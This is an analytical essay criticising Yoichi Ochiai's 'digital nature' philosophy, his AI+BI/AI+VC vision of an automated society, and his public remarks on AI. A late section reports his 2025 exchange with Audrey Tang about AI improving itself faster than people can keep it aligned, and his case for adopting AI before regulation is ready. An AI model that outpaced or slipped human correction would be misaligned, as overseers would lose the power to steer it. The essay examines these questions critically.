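# Criticisms of Yoichi Ochiai's techno-optimism and public commentary on AI

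## What does Ochiai claim about computers, AI and society?

Yoichi Ochiai, born in Tokyo in 1987, is a Japanese media artist, computer scientist and entrepreneur. He is a professor at the University of Tsukuba, where he directs the Research and Development Center for Digital Nature, and since 2025 he has also been an associate professor at the University of Tokyo. He founded and runs Pixie Dust Technologies, which makes devices for controlling sound, light and touch. Its shares traded on Nasdaq from August 2023 until the company went private in 2024. His art has won the Prix Ars Electronica, a leading award for media art. His views on work, care and AI also reach policymakers and the public outside the art world. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Yoichi Ochiai*, he advises Japanese government bodies on intellectual property, digital reform and Moonshot, a state programme for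 ambitious research. Since 2017 he has hosted a weekly discussion programme on NewsPicks, a business news service.

### Digital nature

Most of what Ochiai says about AI is based on an idea he calls digital nature, a world in which computation and matter form one environment, so "natural" and "artificial" are no longer separate kinds. His essay *万博を終えて* ("After the Expo", 2026) describes a nature in which people, things, computers and data connect with one another and lose their old structure. He traces the idea to about 2015 and considers this future inevitable.

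Ochiai's argument starts from the spread of computers into everything around us. In *A Fulfilling Life in Harmony with Digital Nature*, an August 2025 interview from the Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research, he supports this with figures on mass. Plants make up about 90% of the weight of living things and humans less than 1%, but around 2020 the total mass of human-made objects overtook that of all living things. He adds that most artificial objects now contain computers, so in material terms people already live in digital nature. This last step is weak because most human-made mass is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt, so the crossover is very weak evidence of how much of what people have built contains computers.

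Ochiai makes a better point in the same interview when he says that people see a rural landscape as nature, although farmers and engineers shaped nearly all of it. He thinks people have not yet learned to see digital society as nature too, and he wants to help them do so.

Ochiai's idea also concerns the relation between weightless images and physical objects. As a doctoral student, he worked on acoustic levitation, in which ultrasonic waves hold small particles in the air while a computer moves them. His system Pixie Dust, which a major computer graphics conference accepted in 2014, used this to draw mid-air images made of physical particles. A later project, Fairy Lights, used extremely short laser pulses to make points of light appear in the air. From work like this, together with digital fabrication and the control of living organisms, he came to sense that nature and computation are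 equivalent.

Ochiai himself presents this equivalence as an intuition, and it is best treated as one. The floating particles are good evidence that a computer can control matter precisely enough to draw with it, but no display can settle the much larger question of whether a forest or a storm is itself a computation.

Ochiai's paper *null²* (2025) describes digital nature as a view of nature "beyond anthropocentrism", meaning one that no longer treats humans as the centre and measure of everything. In this view, once computers are part of the environment and no longer simply tools, people are not the only things in it that sense, make and respond. In a diagram Ochiai drew for the Tsukuba interview, people in the older kind of society work with machines to make things, while in digital nature, machines equipped with AI carry out designs by themselves and people choose among the results.

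Choosing is still a considerable job. In this version, humans lose their monopoly on making things but keep the final say over what gets used, a milder change than "beyond anthropocentrism" might suggest.

### The null² pavilion

Ochiai put these ideas into a building at Expo 2025, the world's fair held in Osaka from April to October that year. The organisers had asked eight people from different fields to produce a pavilion each. His was null², pronounced "nuru-nuru", which is also a Japanese word for something slippery or slimy. The name joins "null", a programmer's term for a value that does not exist, to the Buddhist idea of emptiness. The superscript two refers to the Heart Sutra line "form is emptiness, emptiness is form", which mentions emptiness twice.

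From outside, visitors saw stacked cubes wrapped in a stretchy mirror. Robotic arms pushed and pulled this membrane from behind and loudspeakers shook it with low frequencies, so the reflected sky and crowd rippled. Before travelling to Osaka, ticket-holders got an email prompting them to download two phone apps, one to make a three-dimensional scan of the body and the other to clone the voice and build a conversational AI. The result was an avatar with the visitor's looks, voice and some personal traits, which the visitor could talk to at home.

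Inside was a room with mirrors and LED displays on the walls, floor and ceiling. In one mode, visitors stood outside the room and watched artificial life forms multiply in the reflections. In the other, Dialogue Mode, they went in, and the system picked three of them at random. Their avatars appeared on a moving LED column about two metres tall and held live conversations with the people they represented. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produced the dialogue and used it to generate images and sound for each person. Afterwards, visitors walked past a timeline of human technology and belief and into a modern version of a tea room.

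The pavilion illustrates Ochiai's theory of digital nature. Its wall is both architecture and a display, and the visitor is present both as a body and as data that can respond. Ochiai told Kubodera (2025), in *Yoichi Ochiai, the artist behind the media art pavilion*, that people can understand digital nature through concepts or diagrams, but grasp it "in a far more embodied way" when a sculpture bigger than they are starts to speak. He has also suggested that, outside art, an emergency crew might get information by questioning an unconscious person's digital double.

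Ochiai estimated that close to 100,000 people a day came to look at the null² pavilion. Perhaps two or three thousand a day got in during the early weeks, and he later added a walk-through mode for people who had lost the ticket lottery. The pavilion brought his idea to a large audience, but in a fairly gentle form, because visitors had agreed to make their double and could walk away from it.

### Three books

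Ochiai had set out the thinking behind the pavilion years earlier in *The Century of Magic* (*魔法の世紀*), published in November 2015. He argues there that advanced technology is bringing back the magic that science seemed to have driven out of the world. People now use smartphones the way the first people to use fire did, benefiting from the result without understanding the cause. "Magic" here means the everyday use of things whose workings the user does not understand. In the essay on the Expo he adds another sense, the power to bring anything into the present moment, as a phone does with the world's information. Magic in the first sense is not obviously good, because a person who does not understand how a device works is also less able to notice when it goes wrong.

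In *Japan Revitalization Strategy* (*日本再興戦略*, January 2018), Ochiai turned to national policy. His main claim is that Japan can recover by treating its falling and ageing population as a reason to adopt new technology early, and by no longer measuring itself against an imported idea of "the West".

Ochiai set out the philosophy most fully that June in *Digital Nature* (*デジタルネイチャー*, 2018). The subtitle refers to computers that have become pantheistic, present in everything as a pantheist's god is, and to *wabi* and *sabi*, the Japanese taste for plain and weathered things. His main claim is that people, objects and computers are coming to form a single ecology. He compares this with the Kegon Buddhist teaching that all things pass into one another without obstruction. He thinks a network with no centre, whose devices connect directly to each other, has the same structure.

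### The case for his optimism

The argument for automation starts from Japan's shrinking workforce and growing number of old people. A machine that can do a clerk's or a carer's job threatens somebody's living when workers are plentiful, but when they are scarce it can keep a bus route or a care home running where the work might otherwise go undone. In *Sustainable futures*, a 2021 profile, Ochiai told Matthew Lee, for example, that Japan has forests nobody manages properly and that AI could help look after them. If this argument is right, a country like Japan has less to fear from automation than most, and more to lose by delaying it.

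The demographic argument probably holds better for the country as a whole than for any one worker. Tanabe (2019), in *ＡＩ、ＩｏＴ時代の雇用大ミスマッチにどう対応するか*, a paper on job mismatches that discusses the proposals in *Digital Nature*, cites a Mitsubishi Research Institute projection that in 2030 Japan will have too many production and clerical workers and a shortage of 1.7 million specialists. Ochiai does outline how people might live in an automated society, either supported by AI and a basic income or taking risks with AI and venture capital, but the country's need for engineers does not by itself enable a displaced clerk to become one.

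Ochiai's most concrete examples concern disability. He spoke to Lee about automatic subtitles that let deaf people follow video meetings and about voice recognition for blind people, and he had directed a fashion show that used new technology to make clothes for people with disabilities. xDiversity, a research project he leads, has worked on self-driving wheelchairs, walking with prosthetic legs, and concerts for people who cannot hear them. These examples reflect the view that disability comes partly from the body and partly from surroundings that suit only some bodies, and that computers can change the surroundings. The Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research's *Pioneering New Frontiers in Digital Nature* similarly describes his research aim as widening human sight, hearing and touch.

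The same reasoning covers old age, since most people who live long enough will lose some hearing, sight or mobility. Unlike much of Ochiai's philosophy, it can also be checked, by seeing whether the subtitles let someone follow the meeting.

Ochiai also thinks Eastern traditions offer a better frame for a world of connected things than the idea of a separate individual who owns data, gives consent and authors works, which much of the debate about AI assumes. Besides Kegon, he draws on the Japanese folk craft movement, Shinto's many gods, and the Buddhist teaching that every living being has the Buddha-nature. A talking double or a tool with something like a mind may offend people less if they already think of the self as made up of its relations to other things.

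The modest form of this view is that no single tradition should set the terms for everybody. Ochiai said something close to this when he told Lee, in discussing sustainability, that every community will find its own way and that the rich countries' perspective is not the only one that counts. This seems hard to dispute, and the case for his optimism needs nothing more. In his essay on the Expo, Ochiai makes a more ambitious claim. He writes that building the pavilion around Buddhist emptiness was not a matter of personal taste, because such a vision necessarily comes with the age of digital nature. It is difficult to hold both views, because if communities really will find different ways to live with computers, some will presumably do so without Buddhist emptiness.

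### What he has said about AI since 2023

Ochiai told the Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research in August 2025 that he had worked on generative AI since about 2015. He recalled that "generative AI" became one of Japan's buzzwords of the year in 2023, and said the experience had given him a stronger sense of how research connects with society.

Ochiai's statements from late 2025 describe sweeping changes but give no timetable. *Digital Nature Revisited* (Ochiai and Shimizu, 2025), from November, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across the board. It treats AGI as a hypothesis, in which such a system might run whole ecosystems through networks of sensors. In the essay on the Expo, dated 22 December 2025, Ochiai writes that civilisation has reached a turning point. He adds large language models to his examples of magic that people use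 without understanding, and observes that they deliver expert knowledge instantly. He expects AI to inhabit ordinary objects, so that furniture and fruit begin to talk, and he sees the lines between author and reader, or between a paper's writer and its reviewer, already fading. Neither text gives a date for human-level AI, and a prediction as open-ended as dissolving boundaries is hard to test, so the two texts offer little basis for judging Ochiai as a forecaster.

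Ochiai's first commercially published novel, *すべては計算でできている* ("Everything Is Made of Computation", September 2026), treats human beings as computing devices with brains and bodies. In it, a 29-year-old systems engineer talks through envy, marriage and bereavement with an AI. Ochiai says in Real Sound's interview *1文字も書いていない？* ("Didn't Write a Single Character?", 2026) that he did not write a single character of the book. A language model wrote the text and the afterword, and AI made the cover. He did not let himself correct the prose by hand or even tell the model which passage to fix.

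Ochiai first built software around an existing model, with rules and repeated steps to keep it on task, but found the prose flat. From February 2026 he also trained a model on his own writing, and in July it suddenly improved. The training data came to 350 million characters, which he estimates is equal to about 4,000 paperbacks. Training on his books alone had produced something like parody, and adding his roughly 250 academic papers gave it no personality, because papers follow a fixed form. The improvement came from private and spoken language in old diaries, emails, chat logs and interview transcripts.

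This complicates Ochiai's view that machines make things and humans choose. He did choose, but most of his work went into building the data and the model, and the book's voice came from about twenty years of one person's messages and talk. He draws a similar lesson in the interview's headline, where he says that a life without flavour produces no individuality, a rather humanist view for someone who expects humans to lose their place at the centre.

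Critics have mainly objected that Ochiai's public commentary is vague or grandiose, that it neglects inequality, political power and the risks of AI, and that his remarks on old age and end-of-life care were factually and ethically wrong.

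## Is "digital nature" too vague or too grand to test?

Digital nature can be criticized as vague, for having no fixed meaning, or as grandiose, for claiming too much for computation, and answering one criticism may not answer the other. Few people have made either criticism in a signed review, and *The Century of Magic* seems to have drawn no such review. For *Digital Nature*, the closest thing to one is Tanabe's 2019 article on job mismatches, published in an information education journal at Shiraume Gakuen University. The article is friendly to the book, but Tanabe calls the term "digital nature" abstract and hard to understand.

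### What the term has meant

Ochiai coined the term to name his laboratory when he joined the University of Tsukuba and then used it as the title of the last chapter of *The Century of Magic*. In his 2017 column *ユビキタスからディジタルネイチャーへ* ("From Ubiquitous to Digital Nature"), he describes it as a new view of nature for a world where nobody can tell the virtual from the material or a human from a bot.

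*Digital Nature*, published a year later, contains at least three definitions of the term, all of which Tanabe quotes. On page 13 it is an ecosystem in which computers spread through society, fuse with nature and cover the earth. On page 34 it is both the act of rebuilding existing nature with computing and a philosophy for getting past oppositions such as analogue and digital. On page 57 it is a kind of society that combines the variety of premodern life with the efficiency of modern life. In his 2025 interview with the Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research, Ochiai again calls it "a new view of nature". He also says people already live in it, and it is hard to see how they could if it is a view.

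These definitions all bring computers and nature together, but they describe different kinds of things. If digital nature is an ecosystem, a biologist could in principle look for it, but if it is a philosophy, people can only argue for or against it.

Tanabe could follow an argument about what AI does to industry, but he could not see how inorganic machines could belong to an ecosystem. He also remarks that doctors use CT and MRI scanners every day without thinking of this as a merger of machine and nature. He makes little of this point, but it is a good one, because it suggests that the term "digital nature" may add nothing to facts everyone already accepts.

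Some of the vocabulary adds to the vagueness. The page 34 definition credits living things with the wisdom of "quantisation". In engineering, this means turning a smooth signal into separate steps, and Ochiai probably intends that sense, since he pairs the word with sampling a few pages later. Tanabe, a sympathetic reader who quotes the book at length, appears to take it as a reference to quantum processing inside living bodies, which suggests that the word needed a better explanation.

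Tanabe still recommends the book. He enjoyed how it opens like a Haruki Murakami story and then turns to history and philosophy, and he found the notes careful. He adds that this scholarly style also makes Ochiai look arrogant to some people, which is the closest the article comes to the charge of grandiosity.

### Ochiai's reply

Ochiai's fullest answer is *Digital Nature Revisited*, which he wrote with the philosopher Takashi Shimizu. They concede that the term "remains ambiguously defined", that some people see it as a marketing label for virtual reality or for installations with plants and waterfalls, and that it sometimes serves as a buzzword in commercial branding. They conclude that it covers "a constellation of overlapping practices and ideas" rather than a single phenomenon.

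Ochiai and Shimizu defend the term's ambiguity as potentially "a generative force", because a loose term lets artists, engineers and philosophers explore how matter, computation and living things relate. Geneticists did work productively with the word "gene" for decades before they knew what genes were made of, though they could test their ideas with breeding experiments. Ochiai and Shimizu give no example of something the ambiguity produced that a clearer term would have prevented. Much of the work in their history of the idea is also older than the name "digital nature", so the name's ambiguity cannot have generated it. Ken Perlin, for example, published his noise function, a formula for drawing natural-looking textures, in 1985.

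Ochiai and Shimizu's paper also has a more practical answer, a grid that sorts works by three choices. A work can centre on humans or on other things ("object-oriented"). It can aim at enchantment or at practical use ("implemented"). It can exist mainly in software ("simulated") or in physical or living material ("materialized"). Together these choices make eight classes, two in each row below.

| Name | Centre and aim | Simulated example | Materialized example |
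|---|---|---|---|
| Transcendent | Human-centred, enchanted | A sacred garden in virtual reality | An app that adds digital imagery to a real pilgrimage site |
| Industrial | Human-centred, implemented | A model for planning a city's green space | A farm with sensors and drones |
| Symbiosis | Object-oriented, implemented | A simulated world that AI-driven animals, plants and people share almost as equals | A city biodiversity project that treats animals as co-creators |
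| Animism | Object-oriented, enchanted | A virtual world of non-human avatars with their own spiritual character | An installation that joins Indigenous ritual with electronics |

The grid is useful for making testable claims about particular projects. For example, Ochiai and Shimizu point out that a project advertised as being in harmony with nature may turn out to be Industrial if it mostly exploits nature for human purposes.

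### Two projects on the grid

The null² pavilion is hard to classify as Animism or Transcendent, even though Ochiai's essay on the Expo describes it as an attempt to set up a fragment of digital nature in real space. The other two choices are easier. Its Buddhist theme makes it enchanted and its moving walls make it materialized, although the visitors' doubles were software. A building that moves as if alive suggests Animism, but Ochiai writes in the same essay that the visitors took the leading role, in conversations about what it means to live. That would make it Transcendent, like the pilgrimage app. By Ochiai's own description, then, the best-known work of a philosophy "beyond anthropocentrism" probably belongs in the human-centred half of the grid.

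Ochiai and Shimizu acknowledge that the grid cannot capture every nuance, especially in projects that change over time or combine contradictory ideas. That caveat is reasonable for unusual projects, but null² is hardly one of them.

*Apollo* magazine's profile of Ochiai lists another project from his laboratory, a display that captions conversation in real time for people with hearing loss. The display centres on humans, has a practical purpose and is a physical device, so the three choices easily place it in the Industrial class with the farm. But Ochiai and Shimizu describe that class in terms of efficiency and the control of natural processes for industrial gain, which has little to do with helping a deaf person follow a conversation. It is also not obvious what the display has to do with nature.

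Almost anything also seems to fit somewhere in the grid. A medieval cathedral is human-centred, enchanted and materialized, and a dishwasher differs only in being implemented rather than enchanted. Any boundary has to come from the paper's definition of nature as "a dynamic process of circulating computation and matter". That definition might exclude the cathedral, but it probably includes a dishwasher with a chip inside.

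The grid helps people compare works they have already decided to call digital nature, but it doesn't define the concept or give a reason for applying it to those works.

A defender could reply that Ochiai is not trying to state hypotheses. The World Economic Forum profile describes him as treating philosophical propositions "as things to be built". This is a good defence of the captioning display but a weaker defence of the philosophy, because an engineer who thought digital nature was nonsense could build the same display.

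### Predictions that could have failed

Some of Ochiai's earlier statements were specific enough to test. In the 2017 column, he wrote that people would soon be unable to tell whether they were talking to a program or a person. This was a good forecast for written text, made more than five years before ChatGPT. In a 2025 discussion from NINJAL, Japan's national institute for language research, the language-processing researcher Arase says that large language models have solved the problem of generating fluent text, and that readers can't tell at a glance whether a human or a model wrote it. The other half of the forecast, about the virtual and the material, has been less accurate, since probably few visitors to null² mistook a figure on an LED column for a physical body.

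In *Digital Nature*, Ochiai also argued that people could not update modern ideas without breaking through the limits of language. He predicted that machine learning would help by turning images and sounds directly into other images and sounds, with no words in between. Machines have become much better at this, but language turned out to matter far more than he suggested. In *AIの歴史と未来* ("The History and Future of AI", 2025), an interview with the computer scientist Sadao Kurohashi, one heading describes language understanding as the essence of AI. Ochiai's pavilion and his novel both depended on language models.

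The term "digital nature" is too loose to test, but Ochiai has attached testable predictions to it, and at least one of them was impressive. Their success or failure is weak evidence about whether nature and computation are one thing.

### Does it claim too much for computation?

Ochiai and Shimizu are fairly cautious on that larger question. They write that if algorithms could describe nature, "perhaps" nature itself was, "in part", computational. They also warn that hype about "supernatural" technology can feed illusions of total control over nature.

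Even the cautious version requires a large inference. Perlin's noise function can draw a convincing cloud without modelling how water vapour condenses, so its success is mainly evidence about what satisfies the eye. In a passage from *Digital Nature* that Tanabe quotes, Ochiai imagines a projector that reproduces light so completely that people could not see the difference, and he specifies that he means the resolution of human senses. That is a reasonable claim about human eyesight, but it has the same limit because it still defines what counts as the same by what humans can perceive.

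Takeshi Yoro, an anatomist and insect collector, challenges the book in the interview *人間をノイズととらえる時代に生きる子どもたち* ("Children Living in an Age That Treats Humans as Noise") (2018), though he also calls it the most unusual book of the year. The title first made him impatient, because "digital" and "nature" seemed like opposites. Then he thought of insect photographs that combine only the sharp parts of dozens of shots. Nothing in such a picture is false, but no eye or ordinary camera could capture the insect that way. He says a CT scan is similar, because it is a table of X-ray measurements that a computer has arranged to look like a photograph.

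Yoro thinks the name "digital nature" suits present-day society and says it is not all a lie, but he thinks it describes a loss. In his view, real things change from moment to moment, and digitising them stops time, makes different things "the same" and turns whatever does not fit into noise. He tells of a bank clerk who knew him by sight but still could not proceed without identity documents, so the bank needed only the information about him.

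Ochiai and Yoro disagree about substance. Ochiai sees computation joining nature, while Yoro thinks computation represents nature only by leaving most of it out. Yoro overstates his case when he says that nothing inside a computer changes with time, which is true of a stored photograph but not of a running program. His point about what computation leaves out is stronger, since even a null² double left out most of the person it copied.

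### Two critics of AI in 2019, and AI in 2026

Yoro returned to the subject in the March 2019 issue of *Bungeishunju*. A month earlier, Toru Nishigaki, professor emeritus at the University of Tokyo, had written in *Voice* that AI cannot handle meaning. The Foreign Press Center Japan's *AI and Digital Technology* (2019) summarises both essays alongside an article by Ochiai on using technology to relieve labour shortages. Neither man mentions Ochiai in these summaries, so their arguments are about AI in general, not replies to him.

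Nishigaki had already discussed the subject at length in *AI Genron* (2018). Yamamoto's *Book Review: Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron* describes the book as examining what AI can and cannot do from the perspectives of both technology and philosophy. In the essay, Nishigaki argues that AI puts human knowledge into fixed forms and reaches conclusions by combining deductive steps. He thinks it works in simulations with limited conditions but fails in the real world, where the possible situations are endless. In his view, more computing power would not help, because only living beings interpret meaning. Even a quantum computer would struggle to connect words with several meanings, as a haiku does.

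Yoro's essay makes a similar division. Yoro writes that humans and AI are "completely different", that AI cannot become like a living being, and that it will "never surpass the human brain at an intrinsic level" because it runs on binary algorithms.

Most of this is out of date as a description of what AI can do. Nishigaki's account of deductive steps fits older systems better than language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and deal with requests nobody planned for. They routinely handle words with several meanings, and the best can write a haiku and explain its double meanings. He also doubted that quantity could turn into quality, yet larger models with more data and computing power have gained abilities that smaller ones lacked. In fairness to both critics, Kurohashi says in the 2025 interview that AI became really clever only very recently.

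University entrance exams show the change clearly. In the 2018 interview, Yoro said that mathematicians were warning against overrating computers, and mentioned Noriko Arai, who had entered an AI for the University of Tokyo's exam. According to the editor Kenta Nagakura's newsletter *「頭の良さ」の価値はどこに向かうのか?* ("Where Is the Value of Being Smart Heading?", 2026), ChatGPT failed in 2024, but its 2026 marks would have ranked first at both Tokyo and Kyoto universities.

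Yoro could answer that exam marks have nothing to do with the "intrinsic" level. That may be right, but then no machine's performance could count against his claim, and it is as hard to test as digital nature.

This leaves Nishigaki's philosophical claim that interpreting meaning requires a living being. In *大規模言語モデルが学ぶ「言語」を生む人間の意味生成の理解に向けて*, an article on how humans create meaning, the AI researcher Tadahiro Taniguchi (2023) gives an example of interpretation. A baby cries, its mother takes the cry to mean hunger, and she feeds it. The cry works as a sign because she actively interprets it and acts on it.

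The example only partly supports Nishigaki. It shows that meaning depends on an interpreter and on a baby with something at stake, its need for milk. But if the mother's interpretation is enough to give the cry meaning, a visitor's interpretation can give meaning to the words of a null² double, whether or not the double understands them. Nishigaki also needs the claim that a machine could never be the interpreter. Fluent text doesn't refute that claim, because the dispute is over whether anything has meaning for the machine itself. The difference between silicon and cells doesn't prove it either, without an argument that interpretation depends on being alive.

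## Does Ochiai neglect inequality, political power and the risks of AI?

Ochiai attaches a fairly definite picture of society to the term "digital nature", even if the term itself may be loose. In *Digital Nature* he expects automation to divide people between two ways of life, which he calls AI+BI and AI+VC. BI stands for basic income, a government cash payment to every citizen that covers a minimum standard of living. VC stands for venture capital, money invested in risky new companies.

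### Who falls on each side, and who pays?

On page 58, in a passage that Tanabe quotes, Ochiai argues that AI and other technology will raise output so much that many societies will adopt a basic income (BI) or something close to it. He expects people living the AI+BI way to belong to a highly developed system that keeps society running, working short hours at simple tasks and following instructions from machines. People living the AI+VC way, he says, will try to get outside existing frameworks, using computers to save labour, producing the next innovation and stimulating everybody else.

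Ochiai presents the difference between people who take instructions from machines and the innovators who design them as one of lifestyle. It is also a difference of power, because the people taking instructions have little influence over what the machines are for.

He leaves open who would pay. Besides a basic income, he mentions redistributing capital, handing out financial products and giving people easier access to funds for solving problems. These would have quite different results, because a share in a company gives its owner a claim on future profits, while a new government can cut a cash payment. Paying each of Japan's roughly 123 million people 70,000 yen a month, about the full basic state pension, would cost around 103 trillion yen a year. That is most of the national government's annual budget, although some of the money would replace existing pensions and benefits. The AI+BI life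 therefore depends on automation producing very large profits and on a government strong enough to tax them.

Ochiai does think people can cross from one side to the other. He writes that anyone with a certain grounding can now use the internet to learn an advanced skill quickly, whenever they start. He recommends working like the hero of a Japanese folk tale who starts with a horsefly tied to a piece of straw and keeps trading up. But he also writes that technology now changes faster than people can learn, and that knowledge soon loses its market value. On this account, a clerk could cross into AI+VC but would have to keep learning to stay there.

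Ochiai's own career is an example of the AI+VC life. In December 2017 he gave up his post as an assistant professor at Tsukuba and returned as an associate professor, with a salary from his own company and money he raised from other firms. The arrangement also let him pay the students in his laboratory. Tanabe sees the move as Ochiai choosing to carry the risk himself. That seems fair, but Ochiai had founded the company two years earlier and the university took him back at once. Most people who lose a job have neither advantage. A basic income would help them, because they would still have money to live on if they tried something and failed. This is probably the best argument for combining the two halves of his scheme.

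Tanabe agrees with much of what Ochiai says about work. He thinks the argument over how many jobs will disappear misses the point, since one well-known estimate for the United States was 47% and a later one, which broke each job into separate tasks, was 9%. He thinks it matters more that the content of most jobs will change and that people will need training. He finds Ochiai calm and objective about this, and he welcomes the book's case against schools that turn out identical workers.

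Tanabe objects to the split itself. He thinks AI+BI and AI+VC oversimplify, and he doubts that Ochiai has seriously faced inequality and the problems of old people. He does not fully support a basic income either. His proposals are more practical. He wants better vocational education, second careers as specialists for retired employees, and retraining for people already in work that takes account of its cost and their position in the company. The objection takes up only a few sentences in a friendly paper, but it is a good one. The retraining proposal in particular would give people a way to move from one group to the other with help paying for it, which the book's scheme lacks.

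### What should the computer maximise?

Ochiai has a better answer to the worry that automation will make everyone alike. On page 54 of *Digital Nature* he writes that modern education has trimmed people into identical blocks so that society can stack them. A computer with a statistical model of people can calculate how each one differs from the standard, so it can stack apples and bananas without trimming them. He calls this combination of overall management and individual optimisation the essence of AI. The combination is a version of overall optimisation (*zentai saitekika*), which means using computation to arrange a whole society for the best total result.

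The idea works well in a classroom, where giving one pupil easier exercises takes little away from the others, but it is much harder to apply when people want the same money, land or hospital beds.

In an invented example, a government must choose between two policies that affect three people. Policy A gives them 10, 10 and 1 units of benefit, and policy B gives each of them 6. Which policy is better depends on the formula used to compare them.

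| What the computer maximises | Policy A (10, 10, 1) | Policy B (6, 6, 6) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total | 21 | 18 | A |
| The share of the worst-off person | 1 | 6 | B |
| The sum of the square roots | 7.32 | 7.35 | B, narrowly |

The square root is a simple way to make each extra unit count for less when a person already has a lot. All three formulas are reasonable, and a faster computer would not help anyone choose between them. Somebody has to choose, and whoever does has a great deal of power over the third person.

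That power would grow with the amount of data the system needed. Tanabe quotes Toshiaki Higashihara, then president of Hitachi, who said in 2018 that data tends to collect in governments and that national databases on citizens would become valuable assets. A state that managed society by computer might therefore both set the target and hold the records that people would need to challenge it.

Ochiai might reply that the computer could learn the target from the public. He suggested something like this on 6 May 2025, in a talk at the University of Tokyo with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. The fullest account is nishio's (2025) notes, *Special Lecture by AI Research Group, The University of Tokyo*. The notes are machine-translated and partly summarized by AI, so they are a guide to his arguments but not his exact words. Ochiai argued that people find it very hard to put vague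 desires into words and then pick a politician who matches them. He suggested that this might be easy for AI, which could help with political decisions by capturing something like a collective unconscious.

Such a system could well be better than an election at finding out what people want. But it would not settle the example above, because knowing that all three people want 10 units does not make it possible to give them that amount.

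According to the summary in the notes, Ochiai also warns that a society optimised for calculation and logic, which AI is good at, would neglect people's physical and emotional needs. So he recognises that optimisation can have the wrong aim, but the political problem is what people can do once they notice this.

The philosopher Hiroki Azuma calls what they need "correctability", the theme of his 2023 book *The Philosophy of Correctability*. It means, roughly, that a community can revise its own rules and decisions. A government that relied on computers would need this too. An algorithm can update itself with new data, but if its aim is wrong, more data may only help it pursue that aim more efficiently. Citizens need a way to change the aim, even when the system predicts that they will regret it.

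Takehiro Ohya of Keio University makes a related general argument in *Society 5.0 と人格なき統治* ("Society 5.0 and Governance Without Persons"). Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for a future society that joins online and physical space. Ohya thinks its central purpose is to remove a bottleneck, the human beings who stand between information and things. Sensors, AI and robots would allow a form of government in which people matter mainly as objects of observation, and less as agents who decide for themselves. He expects benefits such as less waste and services that keep going in a pandemic. But he also points out that lying, leniency and disobedience have had a legitimate place in government through law. For example, an automatic gate, unlike a ticket inspector, can let a lost child travel free only if its designers planned for lost children.

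Ohya's argument applies fairly directly to what Ochiai writes on page 54. A system that can stack apples and bananas whole is kinder than one that cuts them into blocks, but under either system the people the fruit stands for have no say in where they are placed.

### What has Ochiai said about the risks of AI?

In *Digital Nature*, Ochiai plays down what he calls the "AI threat". He writes on page 198 that AI engineers, not AI itself, are taking work from existing experts. He argues that computer scientists are moving into every field, and that it is wrong to describe this as AI ruling the world. Tanabe agrees entirely and asks only how workplaces can take them in smoothly.

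This is a sensible correction to stories about robot rulers, but it is not very reassuring. If one profession comes to run much of medicine, transport and education, everyone outside it has reason to worry about concentrated power, even if machines never govern.

By 2025 Ochiai was also raising the risk of losing control of AI. According to nishio, he asked Tang what would happen if AI kept developing itself until people's collective judgement became too slow to keep it aligned, meaning acting as people intend. Tang replied that the demands of human society drive AI's development, so people can keep hold of the steering wheel, and that developers can build norms such as an ethic of care into AI's behaviour. Ochiai has the stronger point, because he was asking about a situation in which people react too slowly to steer.

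His practical advice, however, makes the problem harder. When asked about regulation, he immediately said it would not be ready in time, and compared the situation to an AI car and an AI police car travelling at the same speed. He wanted society to start using AI at once, because AI might finish learning while people were still discussing the rules. When Tang said that AI should improve in a loop with human society, Ochiai objected that humans would become the bottleneck and lose to something that left them out.

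Ochiai is probably right that caution by one group achieves little if its competitors carry on. But it doesn't follow that adopting AI faster makes anybody safer. If AI may develop faster than people can correct it, using more of it sooner is a good idea only if early use teaches them how to control it, and that claim needs its own evidence. Ochiai compared working with AI to brewing sake, in which the master brewer sets the direction but cannot control every detail. In the notes, Nishio makes the good point that brewers keep separate barrels so that one bad batch does not spoil everything. A society that adopts the same few systems everywhere at once lacks that protection.

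Tang had more to say about misuse. Tang wanted to speed up defensive technology, such as equipment for making advanced masks at home, and to regulate offensive technology, such as the means to make a virus at home. Tang also compared a dominant internet service to a motorway without exits, and wanted governments to force companies to let users leave. The proposal was based on the rule that lets mobile phone customers keep their number when they change company. It partly answers Ochiai's complaint about timing, because a right to leave does not have to be rewritten for every new AI model, but it would do little against a home-made virus.

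It was also Tang who warned that rapid AI development alone could concentrate power, or break society apart by giving everyone a powerful AI. When asked about leadership, Ochiai said that a society of many AI agents would need leaders who give direction through equal relationships and empathy. His answer does not include a way for people to remove a bad leader.

Part of the difficulty is how Ochiai thinks about digital nature. He told Tang that digital nature comes about, whereas democracy is something people have to aim for, and then asked what democracy could mean in an age of digital nature. The question is interesting, but the contrast makes digital nature sound beyond human control. Companies decide which systems to build and governments decide whether to buy them, and people can hold both responsible for those decisions.

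### Do his own warnings answer the criticism?

Ochiai deals with political power most directly in *Digital Nature Revisited*, where he and Shimizu discuss "techno-occultism", the worry that people will come to revere advanced computation as "an oracular or omnipotent force". They point out that this reverence can hide the servers, the human work of preparing data and the corporate interests behind the technology. They also report fears that AI-run ecosystems would exclude local and indigenous knowledge.

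Ochiai and Shimizu also write in the paper that if powerful corporations or "tech-savvy elites" do most of the development, indigenous ideas may become decoration while indigenous people gain no real power. Collecting data on natural sites can lead to monitoring or privatisation that benefits investors more than local communities. They conclude that nobody can judge digital nature apart from political economy and property rights, and they admit that their grid of projects does not fully address surveillance or exploitation.

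A critic who says that Ochiai never considers power is therefore wrong, but it is less clear whether he has an adequate response to it. To counter techno-occultism, he and Shimizu recommend media literacy, "transparency of methods" and social and cultural criticism. These are good remedies for false beliefs. A visitor who knows that a language model is producing the speech of a null² double is less likely to treat the double as an oracle. But understanding the whole system would not by itself help a worker who labels training data for low pay. Transparency might help the worker show that the pay is unfair, but raising it would take a law, a union or a willing employer.

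Ochiai and Shimizu come closer to an answer when they write that local people must take part in every stage of planning, designing and governing digital ecologies. Taking part in governing could include the power to refuse, but they don't explain what should happen when a village refuses and a company goes ahead anyway. Their examples also concern indigenous communities and natural sites, so they don't address the situation of a Japanese clerk living on a basic income.

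Ochiai's essay on the Expo, dated a month after the paper, makes the warnings look less central to his thinking. He calls his world of talking objects a new universe alive with spirits, and praises today's "highly democratised" conditions for creative work without mentioning who owns the models that people create with. A short, reflective essay does not have to cover political economy, but the language here is very close to the enchanted language that he and Shimizu had just said could hide such questions.

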